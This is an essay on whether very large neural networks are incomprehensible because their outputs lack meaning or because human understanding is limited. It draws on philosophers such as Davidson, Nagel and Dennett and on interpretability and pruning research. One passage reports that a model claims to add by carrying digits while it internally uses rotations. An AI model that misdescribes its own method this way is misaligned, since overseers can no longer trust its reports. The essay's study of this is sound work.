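# Are Very Large Neural Networks Incomprehensible Because Meaning Is Missing or Because Human Understanding Is Limited?

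## What it means for a network to be incomprehensible

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. It stores what it learns as numbers. The largest networks today are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some hold around a trillion learned numbers, and nobody can tell what the network will do by reading them. Engineers know in full detail how to build and train such a system, but they usually can't explain why it gave a particular answer.

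The text a model writes can also be hard to understand. OpenAI's model o3 writes out its working before it answers, and much of that working is clipped but readable English. But 1a3orn's blog post *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025) quotes a passage that includes "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats a few of the same words more than ten times.

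People tend to explain such a passage by saying either that its words mean nothing and the model reaches its answer some other way, or that they mean something we can't follow. Both explanations are too vague to test, and making them precise requires some basic terms.

### Weights, activations and tokens

The basic operation in a network is a weighted sum. Suppose one unit of the network, called a neuron, receives the numbers 2 and 3 and has the weights 0.5 and −0.2. It computes 0.5 × 2 + (−0.2) × 3 = 0.4. The weights are the numbers a network learns in training and keeps fixed in use. The result, 0.4, is an activation, a number the network computes inside itself while processing one particular input. Feed in 1 and 5 instead and the same weights give −0.5. (Many networks then turn negative results into zero, or bend them in some similar way, because weighted sums of weighted sums only ever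 produce another weighted sum.) Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the activations of the layer below. AlexNet, an early network for labelling photographs, already had over 60 million weights, as Aaron Bornstein reported around 2016 in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, counts "Dog" as one token and the abbreviation "Dg" as two. The network turns the tokens so far into numbers, passes them through its layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and starts again.

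Pretraining sets most of the weights. The network processes a huge amount of human writing, and at each token a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. SE Gyges argues in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that engineers understand the training procedure, because they wrote it, but understand very little of what it produces.

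Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the text of the high-scoring attempts more probable. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends only on whether the final result is correct. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to get models to write a long chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. What that text does for the model is still in dispute. A 2026 column in Quanta Magazine put "reasoning" in air quotes but apologised for doing so, because an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics that May.

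### Three things that can be opaque

When people call a network incomprehensible, they may mean its weights, its activations or its outputs. Someone can understand one of these but not another.

Weights are opaque even though anyone who has the file can print them all. Nobody could work out from 0.5 and −0.2 what the neuron in the example is for, and a real network has vastly more weights, each of which matters only in combination with the rest. Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist whom Bornstein interviewed, thought that understanding AlexNet would require one to "have some understanding of these 60 million numbers".

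A network can be incomprehensible even when its outputs are clear. Gyges asked Claude for a poem about bees and got one that any reader can follow, but Gyges has no idea how the matrices of weights produced it.

Activations fall somewhere in between. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activations that appears when the company's model, Claude, is dealing with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced the pattern to a high value, Claude brought up the bridge even where it made no sense. They had identified what one internal signal stood for without reading the weights one by one.

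Clear text and clear activations can also conflict. Gyges describes research on how language models add. A model appears to represent each number internally as a point on a circle or helix and to add by making one rotation and then another. If a user asks how it got the sum, the model writes that it carried the digits in the normal way. That answer is legible, meaning that a competent human reader can follow it, but it misdescribes the model's method. *State over Tokens* (2025), a paper on what reasoning models write, calls the sequence of symbols the "reasoning tokens" and the same sequence, as a reader of English interprets it, the "reasoning text". The tokens can carry a computation forward from one step to the next even where the English describes it poorly.

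### Opaque to whom

Philosophers of science encountered a version of this problem in computer simulation before large language models existed. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Paul Humphreys, 2008) gave the definition that later writers mostly start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a knower at a given time if and only if the knower does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque when the knower's nature makes it impossible to ever know them all.

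Under both definitions, whether a process is opaque depends on who is studying it. A week's study can remove ordinary opacity but not essential opacity, which depends on the kind of creature doing the studying. A being with a far larger memory might find the same process easy to understand.

Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. Very large networks are clearly opaque for the same reason. If a network has a trillion weights and uses each one in a single multiplication per token, a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 32,000 years to retrace the multiplications for one token.

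That limit is real but not very interesting, because every step in those 32,000 years is arithmetic that a child could check. We can't infer from it whether the network uses concepts we couldn't grasp, which is what people usually mean when they say a machine is beyond our understanding. Humphreys mentions non-human "alien categories" only in a footnote, and leaves open how far humans could understand them.

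Claus Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, questions the phrase "epistemically relevant elements", and the objection seems right. If a simulation is divided into a few large stages, a scientist can know something about all of them, so the simulation no longer counts as opaque. If it is divided into single additions, it is doubtful that anyone needs to know each one. The addition research, for example, found an explanation in the rotations without anyone checking every multiplication. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise, so a good explanation can reduce opacity without anyone retracing the arithmetic. Eric Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds that opacity depends on whether the responsible person can survey the steps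 in time to make the decision. A network might be opaque in Schliesser's sense to a doctor with ten minutes but not to a laboratory with ten years.

With these distinctions in hand, the human-limits explanation can take an exact form. It makes three claims about some weights, activations or text:

- They have content. Their particular form depends on something about the problem, and the model's result depends on that form.
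- They are not interpretable in principle. No human could put the content into terms that some human understands, even given enough time, tools and teaching.
- The obstacle lies in human minds, and a different kind of mind might not face it.

The missing-meaning explanation denies that the network contains meaning to understand. Most evidence offered for the human-limits explanation supports only the much weaker claim that nobody has understood the network so far.

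### Four possibilities

Both everyday explanations are ambiguous. People who say "it means nothing" may or may not accept that the text serves a function for the model, and "we can't follow it" could mean either that we can't yet or that we never could.

1a3orn calls text with no meaning and no effect a spandrel, after the biologists' word for a by-product of evolution that has no function of its own. Reinforcement learning can produce spandrels because it assigns credit crudely. When an attempt succeeds, training makes everything in it slightly more likely, including meaningless text that happened to follow good reasoning. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

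Some text affects a model's reasoning even though it has no apparent meaning. *Thinking Without Words* (2026), a paper on reasoning without readable text, reviews work on filler tokens. Goyal and colleagues found that giving models a meaningless pause token could improve reasoning, because each extra token gives the network more computation before it has to commit to an answer. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) lists further studies in which long meaningless strings helped on certain tasks. 1a3orn suggests that empty text can also help by pushing a stale line of thought further back in the context. In one transcript, the model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" over and over, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then returns to the task coherently. In all these cases, the activations the network computes at those positions may have plenty of content even if the text has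 none, so a finding of "no content" applies only to what was examined.

A network's output can also be incomprehensible because nobody has translated it yet. *The unintelligibility is ours* discusses a chain of thought containing the Chinese string 也不知到, which makes no sense as written. It is a misspelling of 也不知道, "also don't know", in which 道 has been replaced by 到, which sounds the same. People who type Chinese by sound often make this mistake, and the model had apparently learned it from them. Compression causes a milder difficulty. In June 2026 Anthropic described the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. According to the review *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, Anthropic also reported that some passages from Claude Sonnet 5 had no spaces between words, but that the model's reasoning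 was generally not fully inscrutable.

A network's text or signal would be beyond any human's grasp only if it rested on an alien concept, meaning a distinction that a model uses and that no translation into human concepts captures, or on something too big for any human mind to hold. Gyges argues that size could make a system impossible to understand. If a system is fully optimised, with nothing wasted, then no explanation of it is smaller than the system itself, so a large one is impossible to understand. Gyges does not show that any existing network meets this condition.

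An odd word could move between these possibilities during training. 1a3orn imagines one that starts as a spandrel, persists because it happens to clear the context, and eventually becomes part of an efficient way of reasoning.

### Four tests and their limits

Researchers could remove the text and measure the result. They could propose a reading of it and see whether the reading predicts what the model does next. They could translate it into plain language, have someone who has seen only the plain version translate it back, and let the model continue from there. Or they could try to teach it to a person. Ideally the four possibilities would give different results:

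| | Remove it | Predict from a reading | Translate it and translate back | Teach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No meaning, no effect | Little or no loss | No reading helps | No loss, whatever text comes back | Nothing to learn |
| Effect, no content | Loss, which any filler repairs | No reading helps | No loss, but unrelated text does as well | Nothing to learn |
| Content not yet translated | Loss, which filler does not repair | The right reading works | No loss, and unrelated text fails | Someone learns it |
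| Content no human could grasp | Loss, which filler does not repair | No human reading works | Loss | Everyone fails |

In practice each test leaves something open.

Removing a piece of text or an internal signal tests how much it contributes to the result. 1a3orn expects performance to drop sharply if the removed text is a functional new language, little or not at all if it is spandrels, and somewhere in between if it is filler that clears context. A drop does not establish that the text had meaning, which is why the comparison with arbitrary filler matters. The drop may not come from the missing words, since a chain of thought with gaps is unlike anything in the model's training and may disrupt the model for that reason alone. If performance holds up, the same content may occur elsewhere in the text. Text that reads well does not necessarily contribute through its meaning, either. In *Beyond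 Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and Stechly (2025) trained models on reasoning steps unrelated to the problems and got largely comparable performance.

The Anthropic researchers could be confident in their reading of the Golden Gate pattern because, when they intervened, the model did what the reading implied. But a reading can succeed on ordinary cases and fail outside them. Yosinski generated images that excite AlexNet's neurons as strongly as possible. The images were recognisable caricatures of the right objects as long as he required them to resemble natural photographs, but when he dropped that requirement he got pure static, which the network labelled with maximum confidence. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects in Bornstein's article that many explanations may fit what a complex model does: "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?" If a reading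 fails, that counts against it, but a better one may still exist.

Translating into plain language and back is a more reliable test, because the model must resume without anything the plain version left out. One commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* asked for a similar experiment, in which a model learns to "un-drift" chains of thought whose words have shifted in meaning. The main danger is that a fluent language model can turn gibberish into a sensible plan by solving part of the problem itself, and the translator's work is then mistaken for meaning in the gibberish. A loss after the round trip is also ambiguous, because either a poor translator or untranslatable content could cause it.

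Teaching gives the strongest positive result. If a person learns to read the text and can both explain it and predict from it, then a human can understand it. Prediction alone would not be enough, since people can learn to predict without understanding why their method works. Failure to learn shows far less. Nobody in 1700 could have passed an exam in quantum mechanics, but the subject was not beyond the human mind. Similarly, every result in the bottom row of the table would also occur if the content were perfectly learnable and the readers, translators and teachers were not yet good enough. No number of failures can prove that some content is beyond all humans, so a case for that has to rest at least partly on an argument about what minds and meanings can be.

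## Whether there can be meaning that no human could grasp

The best-known argument against meaning beyond human reach comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who presented it in a lecture in December 1973. Many writers then believed that people in distant cultures or periods sort the world into categories so unlike ours that we cannot translate what they say. Philosophers call such a set of categories a conceptual scheme. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) pointed out that writers who gave the usual examples of such schemes had described them in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi and English could not be matched up, but used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant. The historian Thomas Kuhn used the vocabulary of later scientists to describe how earlier ones saw the world.

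If Davidson is right, nobody could have good reason to say that a network writes in a language too alien for any human to translate, because we would have no grounds for calling its text a language.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson separates total failure of translation, where we can translate no significant range of a language's sentences, from partial failure, where we can translate some sentences and not others. There is a quick argument against total failure: any evidence that we can't interpret some activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson accepts the conclusion but not the shortcut, because it just makes translatability part of the definition of a language. His longer argument runs roughly as follows:

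1. Other people have a conceptual scheme different from ours only if we cannot translate their language.
2. To recognise a language that we cannot translate, we would need some mark of language other than translatability.
3. Philosophers have proposed two marks. A language organises the world (or our experience of it), or it fits the evidence of our senses.
4. Organising requires a collection of separate things. Someone who organises a closet arranges the shoes and shirts in it. If a language organises the same things as ours, it must be a language much like ours, and we could translate a good deal of it.
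5. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. An alien scheme would therefore be one that is "largely true but not translatable".
6. We do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.
7. So neither mark gives us grounds for calling something a language if we could translate none of it.

The argument depends mostly on step 6. Davidson defends this step with a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski set for any theory of truth. The theory must yield, for every sentence of the language, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Writing the second half of that statement requires translating the German.

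Tarski's condition gives Davidson less support than he needs. It tells us how to check a theory of truth for a language that we can translate, but it doesn't follow that sentences we can't translate are not true. Davidson's final wording is also a claim about us, that we "could not be in a position to judge" that others had radically different concepts. Someone could agree with that and still think that such concepts exist and that we would never recognise them.

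In *Esquemas y rudimentos*, Hernández Iglesias, who is sympathetic to Davidson, objects that Davidson's claim that no two languages can be mutually untranslatable conflicts with any account of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. For example, a two-year-old's language has no way to express "mortgage", and the child gets one only by acquiring more language. Davidson's claim looks false if it means translation into our language as it stands today. It is much more plausible if we may add new words and teach people to use them. That version is also more useful here, since something interpretable in principle may take a lot of teaching.

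Davidson also considers whether a chain of translators could show that a language is beyond us. In his example, we can translate Saturnian into English and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians are translating. Even if they seem to tell us so, we should wonder whether we have translated them correctly. The same doubt would arise if one AI model produced gibberish and another produced an English report that the gibberish was profound but untranslatable. We would understand the report, but we would still need an independent reason to believe it.

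Partial failure is closer to the real cases. When a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and says "Look at that handsome yawl", you conclude that your friend uses the word "yawl" differently rather than that they have misidentified the boat. You can conclude this because you understand nearly everything else your friend says. Davidson argues that all interpretation works this way. We can't learn what speakers mean without assuming that they are right about most things. Philosophers call this assumption charity. When some disagreement remains, we don't have to attribute it to different concepts rather than different beliefs. So partial failure doesn't firmly support the idea of an alien scheme either.

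Language models learn from human writing, and their strange passages usually come in the middle of ordinary English, as the "vantage" passage in 1a3orn's transcript does. Researchers also know what problem the model was working on, and they can rerun the model on a thousand variations of that problem, which no field linguist can do with a speaker. On Davidson's account, these are good conditions for interpretation. His method may still not apply to models, because it begins with sentences that a speaker holds to be true, and nobody has shown that a model holds anything true when it repeats "vantage".

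### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out the exchange. Nagel attacks the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could conceive, and he names Davidson as someone committed to it. He calls the idea that our capacity for thought limits what the universe contains "crazily self-important".

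Nagel counts a thing as beyond us only if none of us could ever conceive of it, and he uses "we" for people whose minds are not dramatically better or worse than his own. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it falling, but it still counts as conceivable because that person could see some and learn the concept.

He then imagines people whose minds stay permanently at the age of nine. We understand some truths that they never will, and a philosopher among them would be wrong to argue that every truth must be one they could grasp. Likewise, there could be beings who understand truths that we never will. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books similarly suggests that we may be no more able to grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics than a dog is to understand calculus.

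Edward argues that the comparison, though persuasive, doesn't refute Davidson. Nagel explains why most of us find it natural to believe in truths beyond our reach. Davidson knew his view was unnatural but supported it by appealing to Tarski, which Nagel never discusses. Edward compares Nagel's argument to a case against determinism that merely explains why people like to believe in free will.

Edward gives a better example. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and they show how on the board, but the child still can't follow. The players try other positions and find that the child understands simple cases and will never understand complicated ones. The child knows every concept in the explanation, such as kings and moves, but can't put them together in an explanation that long.

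A truth can therefore be translatable into our language and still be beyond our understanding. Davidson could accept that superior beings know truths we'll never understand, as long as someone can state those truths in English. Edward concludes that Nagel was wrong to accuse Davidson of limiting reality to human thought.

Nagel's example of the nine-year-olds describes a real limit on understanding, but not a failure of translation, so it doesn't show that there is untranslatable meaning. The nine-year-olds aren't just slow learners, because Nagel makes their condition permanent and more time wouldn't help. They speak the same language as we do, and a patient teacher could define a good deal of calculus for them in small steps, beginning with counting and comparing. They might check each step and never see why the result holds, much like the child at the chessboard.

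To show that some meaning is untranslatable, Nagel would need a concept that nobody could build from simpler ones the nine-year-olds already have. Such concepts may exist, but mathematics is a poor place to look for them, because mathematicians define nearly everything in terms of a few basic notions. A neural network is a mathematical object, and each of its operations is simple arithmetic. So Nagel's example best supports the idea that networks may be too large for us to understand. The claim that they contain concepts no human could grasp would need a separate argument.

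### Closed minds and strange minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn tried to supply such an argument, though his subject was the brain. In "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989), he called a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if the way it forms concepts can never allow it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp properties that rats cannot, and we can grasp properties that monkeys cannot. McGinn insisted that closure has no bearing on whether the property is real. The property may be ordinary, and another kind of mind may grasp it easily.

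McGinn argued that humans cannot grasp whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He reasoned that introspection gives us access only to consciousness, and perception only to the brain's physical properties. The theories we build to explain what we perceive introduce only more properties of the same physical kind. If these are our only ways of forming new concepts, we cannot form a concept of the property that connects the brain to consciousness.

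Philosophers dispute whether this argument works for consciousness, and nobody seems to have a comparable one for networks. Such an argument would have to identify the ways humans form concepts and show that none of them would let us grasp something the network uses. Repeated failure to interpret a model doesn't show that. Researchers can also record every activation in a network exactly and change any of them, which they can't do with a brain. That access doesn't guarantee understanding, but it makes it harder to claim in advance that no method could lead to it.

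Murray Shanahan's essay "Conscious Exotica" (2016) raises a similar problem about consciousness. Shanahan, a researcher in AI and cognitive robotics, arranges possible beings by how humanlike they are and by their capacity for consciousness. The "void of inscrutability" is his name for the region that would hold beings whose consciousness was too strange for us ever to discern. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he resists the idea that their consciousness would be a private fact, hidden from every possible observer. That reasoning resembles Davidson's. But a model's unreadable text could carry information that the model needs even if the model feels nothing, and a conscious being could produce noise. The phrase therefore doesn't support the human-limits explanation of unreadable text.

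### Dennett's test for a real pattern

"Real Patterns" (1991), a paper by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, offers a way to argue that there can be structure nobody has noticed, without first deciding what meaning is. Dennett says that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a full copy of them, whether or not anyone can come up with that description. Other creatures, with other senses or interests, might notice patterns that we miss.

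Here are thirty bits:

100010011010111100010011010111

The bits 100010011010111100010011010111 look like coin tosses, but a simple rule generates them. The string starts with 1000, and each later bit is 1 if the bits three and four places back differ and 0 if they match. The rule takes more room to write out than these thirty bits do, and an observant reader might notice that the string repeats after fifteen bits. But if the rule instead compares the bits three and twenty places back, starting from any twenty bits that are not all zeros, the string runs for more than a million bits before it repeats.

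Copying a million bits of that longer string one by one takes a million bits. Writing the rule as a hundred-character sentence, at eight bits per character, takes 800 bits, and the starting bits add 20. So 820 bits are enough to reproduce the whole string and predict the next bit. By Dennett's test the pattern is real, and it was real before anybody knew the rule.

The pattern also survives errors. If we flip a thousand bits at random, the rule still works once we add a list of their positions. Each position takes 20 bits, so the description grows to 20,820 bits, about 2 per cent of the original data. Dennett stresses that real patterns can be noisy like this and that different people may reasonably prefer a short description with more errors or a longer one with fewer.

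This explains how a network could have structure that nobody has found, or structure too large for us to grasp. If the shortest useful description of a network with a trillion weights were a billion bits long, it would be at least a thousand times shorter than a list of the weights, but it would still fill about 250 novels. The pattern would be real, but nobody could hold it in mind. Whether any actual network is like that is an empirical question.

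Still, a real pattern may not mean anything. The string above has a pattern but isn't about anything. The o3 passage about "illusions" is so repetitive that a computer could compress it easily, but that doesn't show that it contains a thought. The test has to cover more than the text to bear on meaning. Researchers could collect the text the model wrote and the answer it gave for each of ten thousand problems. If knowing both the problems and the text allows a shorter description of the answers than knowing the problems alone, the text carries information about the model's answers. Researchers would then have to change the text to find out whether the model uses that information.

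### Whether any model output has meaning

Some philosophers of language think that nothing a language model writes has meaning, so the question about gibberish does not arise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning on a given occasion only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

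They begin with an ambiguous sentence. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people judge that Sita said something false. Her sentence was true on the interpretation that was more natural for her listeners, but her intention still determined what she said.

The same point applies to all words, not only ambiguous ones. Sounds and marks have no meaning of their own, and the same ones could belong to endless possible languages. "Boot", for example, can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that to use a word with its ordinary meaning, a speaker has to connect with one community's conventions, which takes beliefs about what words mean and an intention to express something. They think a child can meet these requirements,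 because the intention can consist simply in the fact that a certain thought explains what the child says.

They give several reasons to think models lack even that. Software splits text into tokens by frequency, so tokens often fail to match units of meaning. Each token becomes a number, and "bat" gets the same number for the animal and the equipment. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its data as language. A language model learns only to predict tokens, and it picks each one partly at random.

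Nissani's *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a thought experiment. Imagine two communities, perhaps humans and intelligent ants, whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts. By coincidence, their languages have the same set of written words, and each word follows the others with the same probabilities. A model that learned only those probabilities could not identify which community's concepts its words expressed. The argument works only if this coincidence is possible, and Nissani treats a language as a one-to-one pairing of words with concepts. With tens of thousands of words in complicated relations, it isn't obvious that the languages of two unrelated worlds could match.

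The claim about "bat" is also too strong. The token enters the network as the same number each time, but each layer then mixes in information from the other words, so the activations at "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. A model may also have something like the required intention. The Golden Gate pattern that Anthropic found is an internal state that corresponds to the bridge and makes the model write about it, which comes close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of an implicit intention. They would probably reply that the pattern tracks words about the bridge rather than the bridge itself. The dispute would then depend on what it takes for an internal state to be about something.

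Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask what follows if language models are like libraries, which pass on information without having beliefs. They say that an author's own words have basic meaning. A photocopy of those words has derivative meaning, which comes from the original, even though the photocopier intends nothing. They argue that a language model's text can also have derivative meaning, even when the sentences are new, because training makes the model sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

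Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy is meaningful only because copying preserves the meaning of the original, and a model doesn't preserve any particular text. They also deny that models are sensitive to intelligibility. If English words had different meanings but occurred in the same patterns, a model would learn the same weights and write the same sentences, so it must be responding to the patterns. They think we *attribute* meaning to the output, as we might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence. They call this "ersatz" meaning but accept that we can learn a great deal from it.

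Whatever its merits, their argument doesn't help to explain unreadable text. By that argument, neither "Illusions illusions marinade" nor a correct set of directions from Jackson Heights to New York University has any literal meaning if a model wrote it. Anyone who uses the argument to dismiss the gibberish must also dismiss the directions. The two differ only in how useful it is to pretend that somebody meant them, which leaves the original question of what the text does and whether people can read it.

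Lederman and Mahowald can separate the two cases. They consider unigram models, which choose each word by its overall frequency and ignore the words around it. They argue that such a model can produce meaningful words but not meaningful sentences. This fairly describes some model gibberish, which consists of English words in a sequence that isn't English. Their theory also suggests that trouble might begin with outcome-based reinforcement learning. Unlike pretraining, it doesn't favour intelligible writing, so the text before the answer may become less sensitive to whether anyone could understand it.

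### Meaning from outside the system, and meaning without rules

Other philosophers, called externalists, think that meaning depends on a system's history and surroundings and doesn't require the system to have intentions. Cappelen and Dever (2021) develop this view in *Making AI Intelligible* with the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her credit. The bank can show her about 150,000 connections and all the arithmetic, but these don't explain it. The training history comes closer to an explanation, because programmers adjusted the network until its outputs matched scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same program might have ended up estimating people's politics.

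Cappelen and Dever think philosophers built their theories of meaning around human beings and should remove the parts that apply only to humans. On their view, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye report it, a system can refer to the main causal source of the relevant information in its training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model trained on text about many people named Muhammad might have no main source for the name, or might refer to a famous boxer whenever it writes to a customer named Muhammad. They also point out that effects don't generally represent their causes.

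Under externalism, unreadable output could have a definite content that nobody can work out by looking at it, because the content depends on how the output came to play its role. But the account works best where training ties an output to something in the world, as it tied the 550 to the assessors' scores. Lucie also points to a neuron in the middle of the network, which has produced the number 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank says that it doesn't mean anything by itself. The steps before the answer in a chain of thought trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning are in much the same position, since nothing in the training ties them to anything in particular.

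*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024; published in English in 2026) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that people who demand to know a network's rules are asking for the wrong thing. We can list the features of a cat, but we would need a rule for applying the list, another rule for applying that rule, and so on without end. People learn to use "cat" by using it with others. Engineers turned to networks because they could not write down rules for such tasks, so Demichelis finds it odd that they now expect to find the rules inside. Researchers can still study how a model uses a word and which inputs matter, which Demichelis calls interpretation to distinguish it from full explanation.

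The regress is a good reason not to expect a complete rulebook for "cat", but it doesn't show that there is nothing to find in other cases. The research on addition found a definite method, which required more than studying how models use the word "plus". Demichelis also assumes that people would reject a machine as random if its responses strayed too far from our meanings. That is true of the answers, which somebody checks, but it need not be true of the text a model writes before its answers if nobody scores that text.

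### What each position predicts

Suppose that a model solves a hard problem, and that one page of its chain of thought is unreadable. Without the page the model fails, and arbitrary filler does not help. The positions then make these predictions:

| Position | What to expect of the page |
|---|---|
| Davidson | With enough surrounding text, people will learn to translate it. If they never can, they have no grounds for calling it language. |
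| Nagel and McGinn | It may have content that no human will ever grasp, however long people try. |
| Edward's chess example | Someone may put it into plain English that no human can follow. |
| Dennett | If it carries a real pattern, some description shorter than the data predicts what the model does with it, whether or not anyone finds that description. |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | It has no literal meaning, and neither do the readable pages around it. |
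| Lederman and Mahowald | The familiar words in it keep a borrowed meaning. The whole has one only if the model is still sensitive to intelligibility. |
| Cappelen and Dever | It may have content that depends on the model's training, even if nobody can read it. |
| Demichelis | People can learn how the model uses the words, but they will not find a complete set of rules behind the use. |

Shanahan's essay makes no prediction about the page, because a model could need it whether or not the model is conscious.

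Several of these predictions could be true of the same page, and an experiment can't decide whether to call what the page does "meaning". Davidson and Nagel disagree about something observable, but an experiment could only partly test it. A successful translation that people understood would show that this page was within human reach, while continued failure wouldn't favor either view. Edward's possibility is easier to detect. The page might survive translation into plain English and back even though no reader can follow the English version. If that happened, and the translator hadn't solved the problem itself, researchers would have good evidence of content that human language can express but that a human mind may be unable to grasp.

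## How much of a trillion-weight network's space is used

A network could be too large for anyone to understand without containing a single alien concept. People who suspect this often imagine a trillion weights as a vast space that is mostly unused, and they think strange outputs come from the unused parts. That picture combines three separate claims:

- Training never tries most of the possible settings of the weights.
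- Many weights in a trained network are redundant, so it would work about as well without them.
- Most possible inputs never reach the network, and most possible patterns of activation never occur in it.

Arithmetic is enough to establish the claims about settings and inputs. The claim about redundant weights needs experiments, and those have given mixed results.

### Counting the possibilities

If each weight takes up 8 bits, a trillion weights take up 8 trillion bits, which allow 2^(8 trillion) settings, or about 10^(2.4 trillion). A training run that adjusts the weights a million times tries about a million of these settings.

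But 8 trillion bits is one terabyte, the size of an ordinary laptop's disk. The disk has as many possible states and will only ever be in a tiny fraction of them. People can still understand the photographs on it, so a huge number of possible states doesn't by itself put what is stored beyond human understanding.

Some of the settings are duplicates. If you swap two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, the network still computes the same thing. There are about 10^35,659 ways to order 10,000 neurons, so a hundred such layers give every network about 10^(3.6 million) equivalent copies. Dividing 10^(2.4 trillion) by that number barely changes the exponent.

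Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that weights drawn at random would land close to a trained model's weights and give almost the same output probabilities. For Pythia 31M, a language model with only 31 million weights, they put the chance at about one in 10^(360 million). Their method tends to underestimate the chance, but finding a language model by drawing weights at random is still not feasible.

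The same kind of count works for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens. If about 10 tokens are plausible continuations at each step, then 10^100 of those texts read as language, or one in 10^400. The figure of 10 is an assumption, and the real number varies a lot from one position to the next. With 100 plausible tokens at each step, one text in 10^300 would read as language.

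So nearly all possible texts are gibberish, and none of them needs explaining until someone or something produces it. The count does show that a model doesn't produce readable text by chance. Even the o3 passage about "illusions" is mostly English words, and a random draw from the vocabulary would look nothing like it.

Activations are sparser still. Suppose that a layer's activations at one token consist of 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each. They have about 10^48,000 possible values. Since there are only 10^500 texts of 100 tokens, almost none of those values can occur at the end of one, even if somebody feeds in every possible piece of gibberish. (Texts of 10,000 tokens are numerous enough to defeat this argument, although hardly any of those are texts that anyone would write.)

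### Weights a network can do without

Researchers have known for decades that they can delete many of a network's weights after training, a process called pruning. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image network with 60 million weights, then removed the weights closest to zero and retrained the rest. This reduced the network to 6.7 million weights with no loss of accuracy.

In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin pruned small image networks, reset the surviving weights to their values before training, and trained the remainder alone. It often performed as well as the full network at a fifth of the size or less. Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) summarises it as the idea that bigger networks do better because they are more likely to contain a small part that happens to start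 with good weights. Large language models can lose a smaller share of their weights, but still a large one. In 2023, Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed at least half of the weights from models with around 175 billion, and the models predicted text almost as well.

Gyges's condition for a system being impossible to understand was that nothing in it is wasted. A network that can lose half of its weights doesn't meet that condition. But the deleted weights may still have been doing something. If two groups of weights do the same job, you can remove either group without noticing a difference, but you can't then remove the other.

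Another line of work measures *intrinsic dimension*, which researchers including Jason Yosinski introduced in 2018. They picked a few random directions in the space of all weights and let training move the network only along those, then added directions until the network reached 90 per cent of its normal performance. A network with about 200,000 weights needed only 750 directions to learn to read handwritten digits. In 2020 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues needed about 200 to adapt a pretrained language model to recognising paraphrases. In the most extreme case so far, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the score of a model with over seven billion weights from 76 to 91 per cent on school maths problems by training 13 numbers (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026).

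The model still uses its other billions of weights. It already solved three quarters of the problems with them before anyone adjusted the 13 numbers. Results like this show that a small adjustment can redirect a pretrained model, but not that a short description can explain how the model works.

### Why random weights favour simple behaviour

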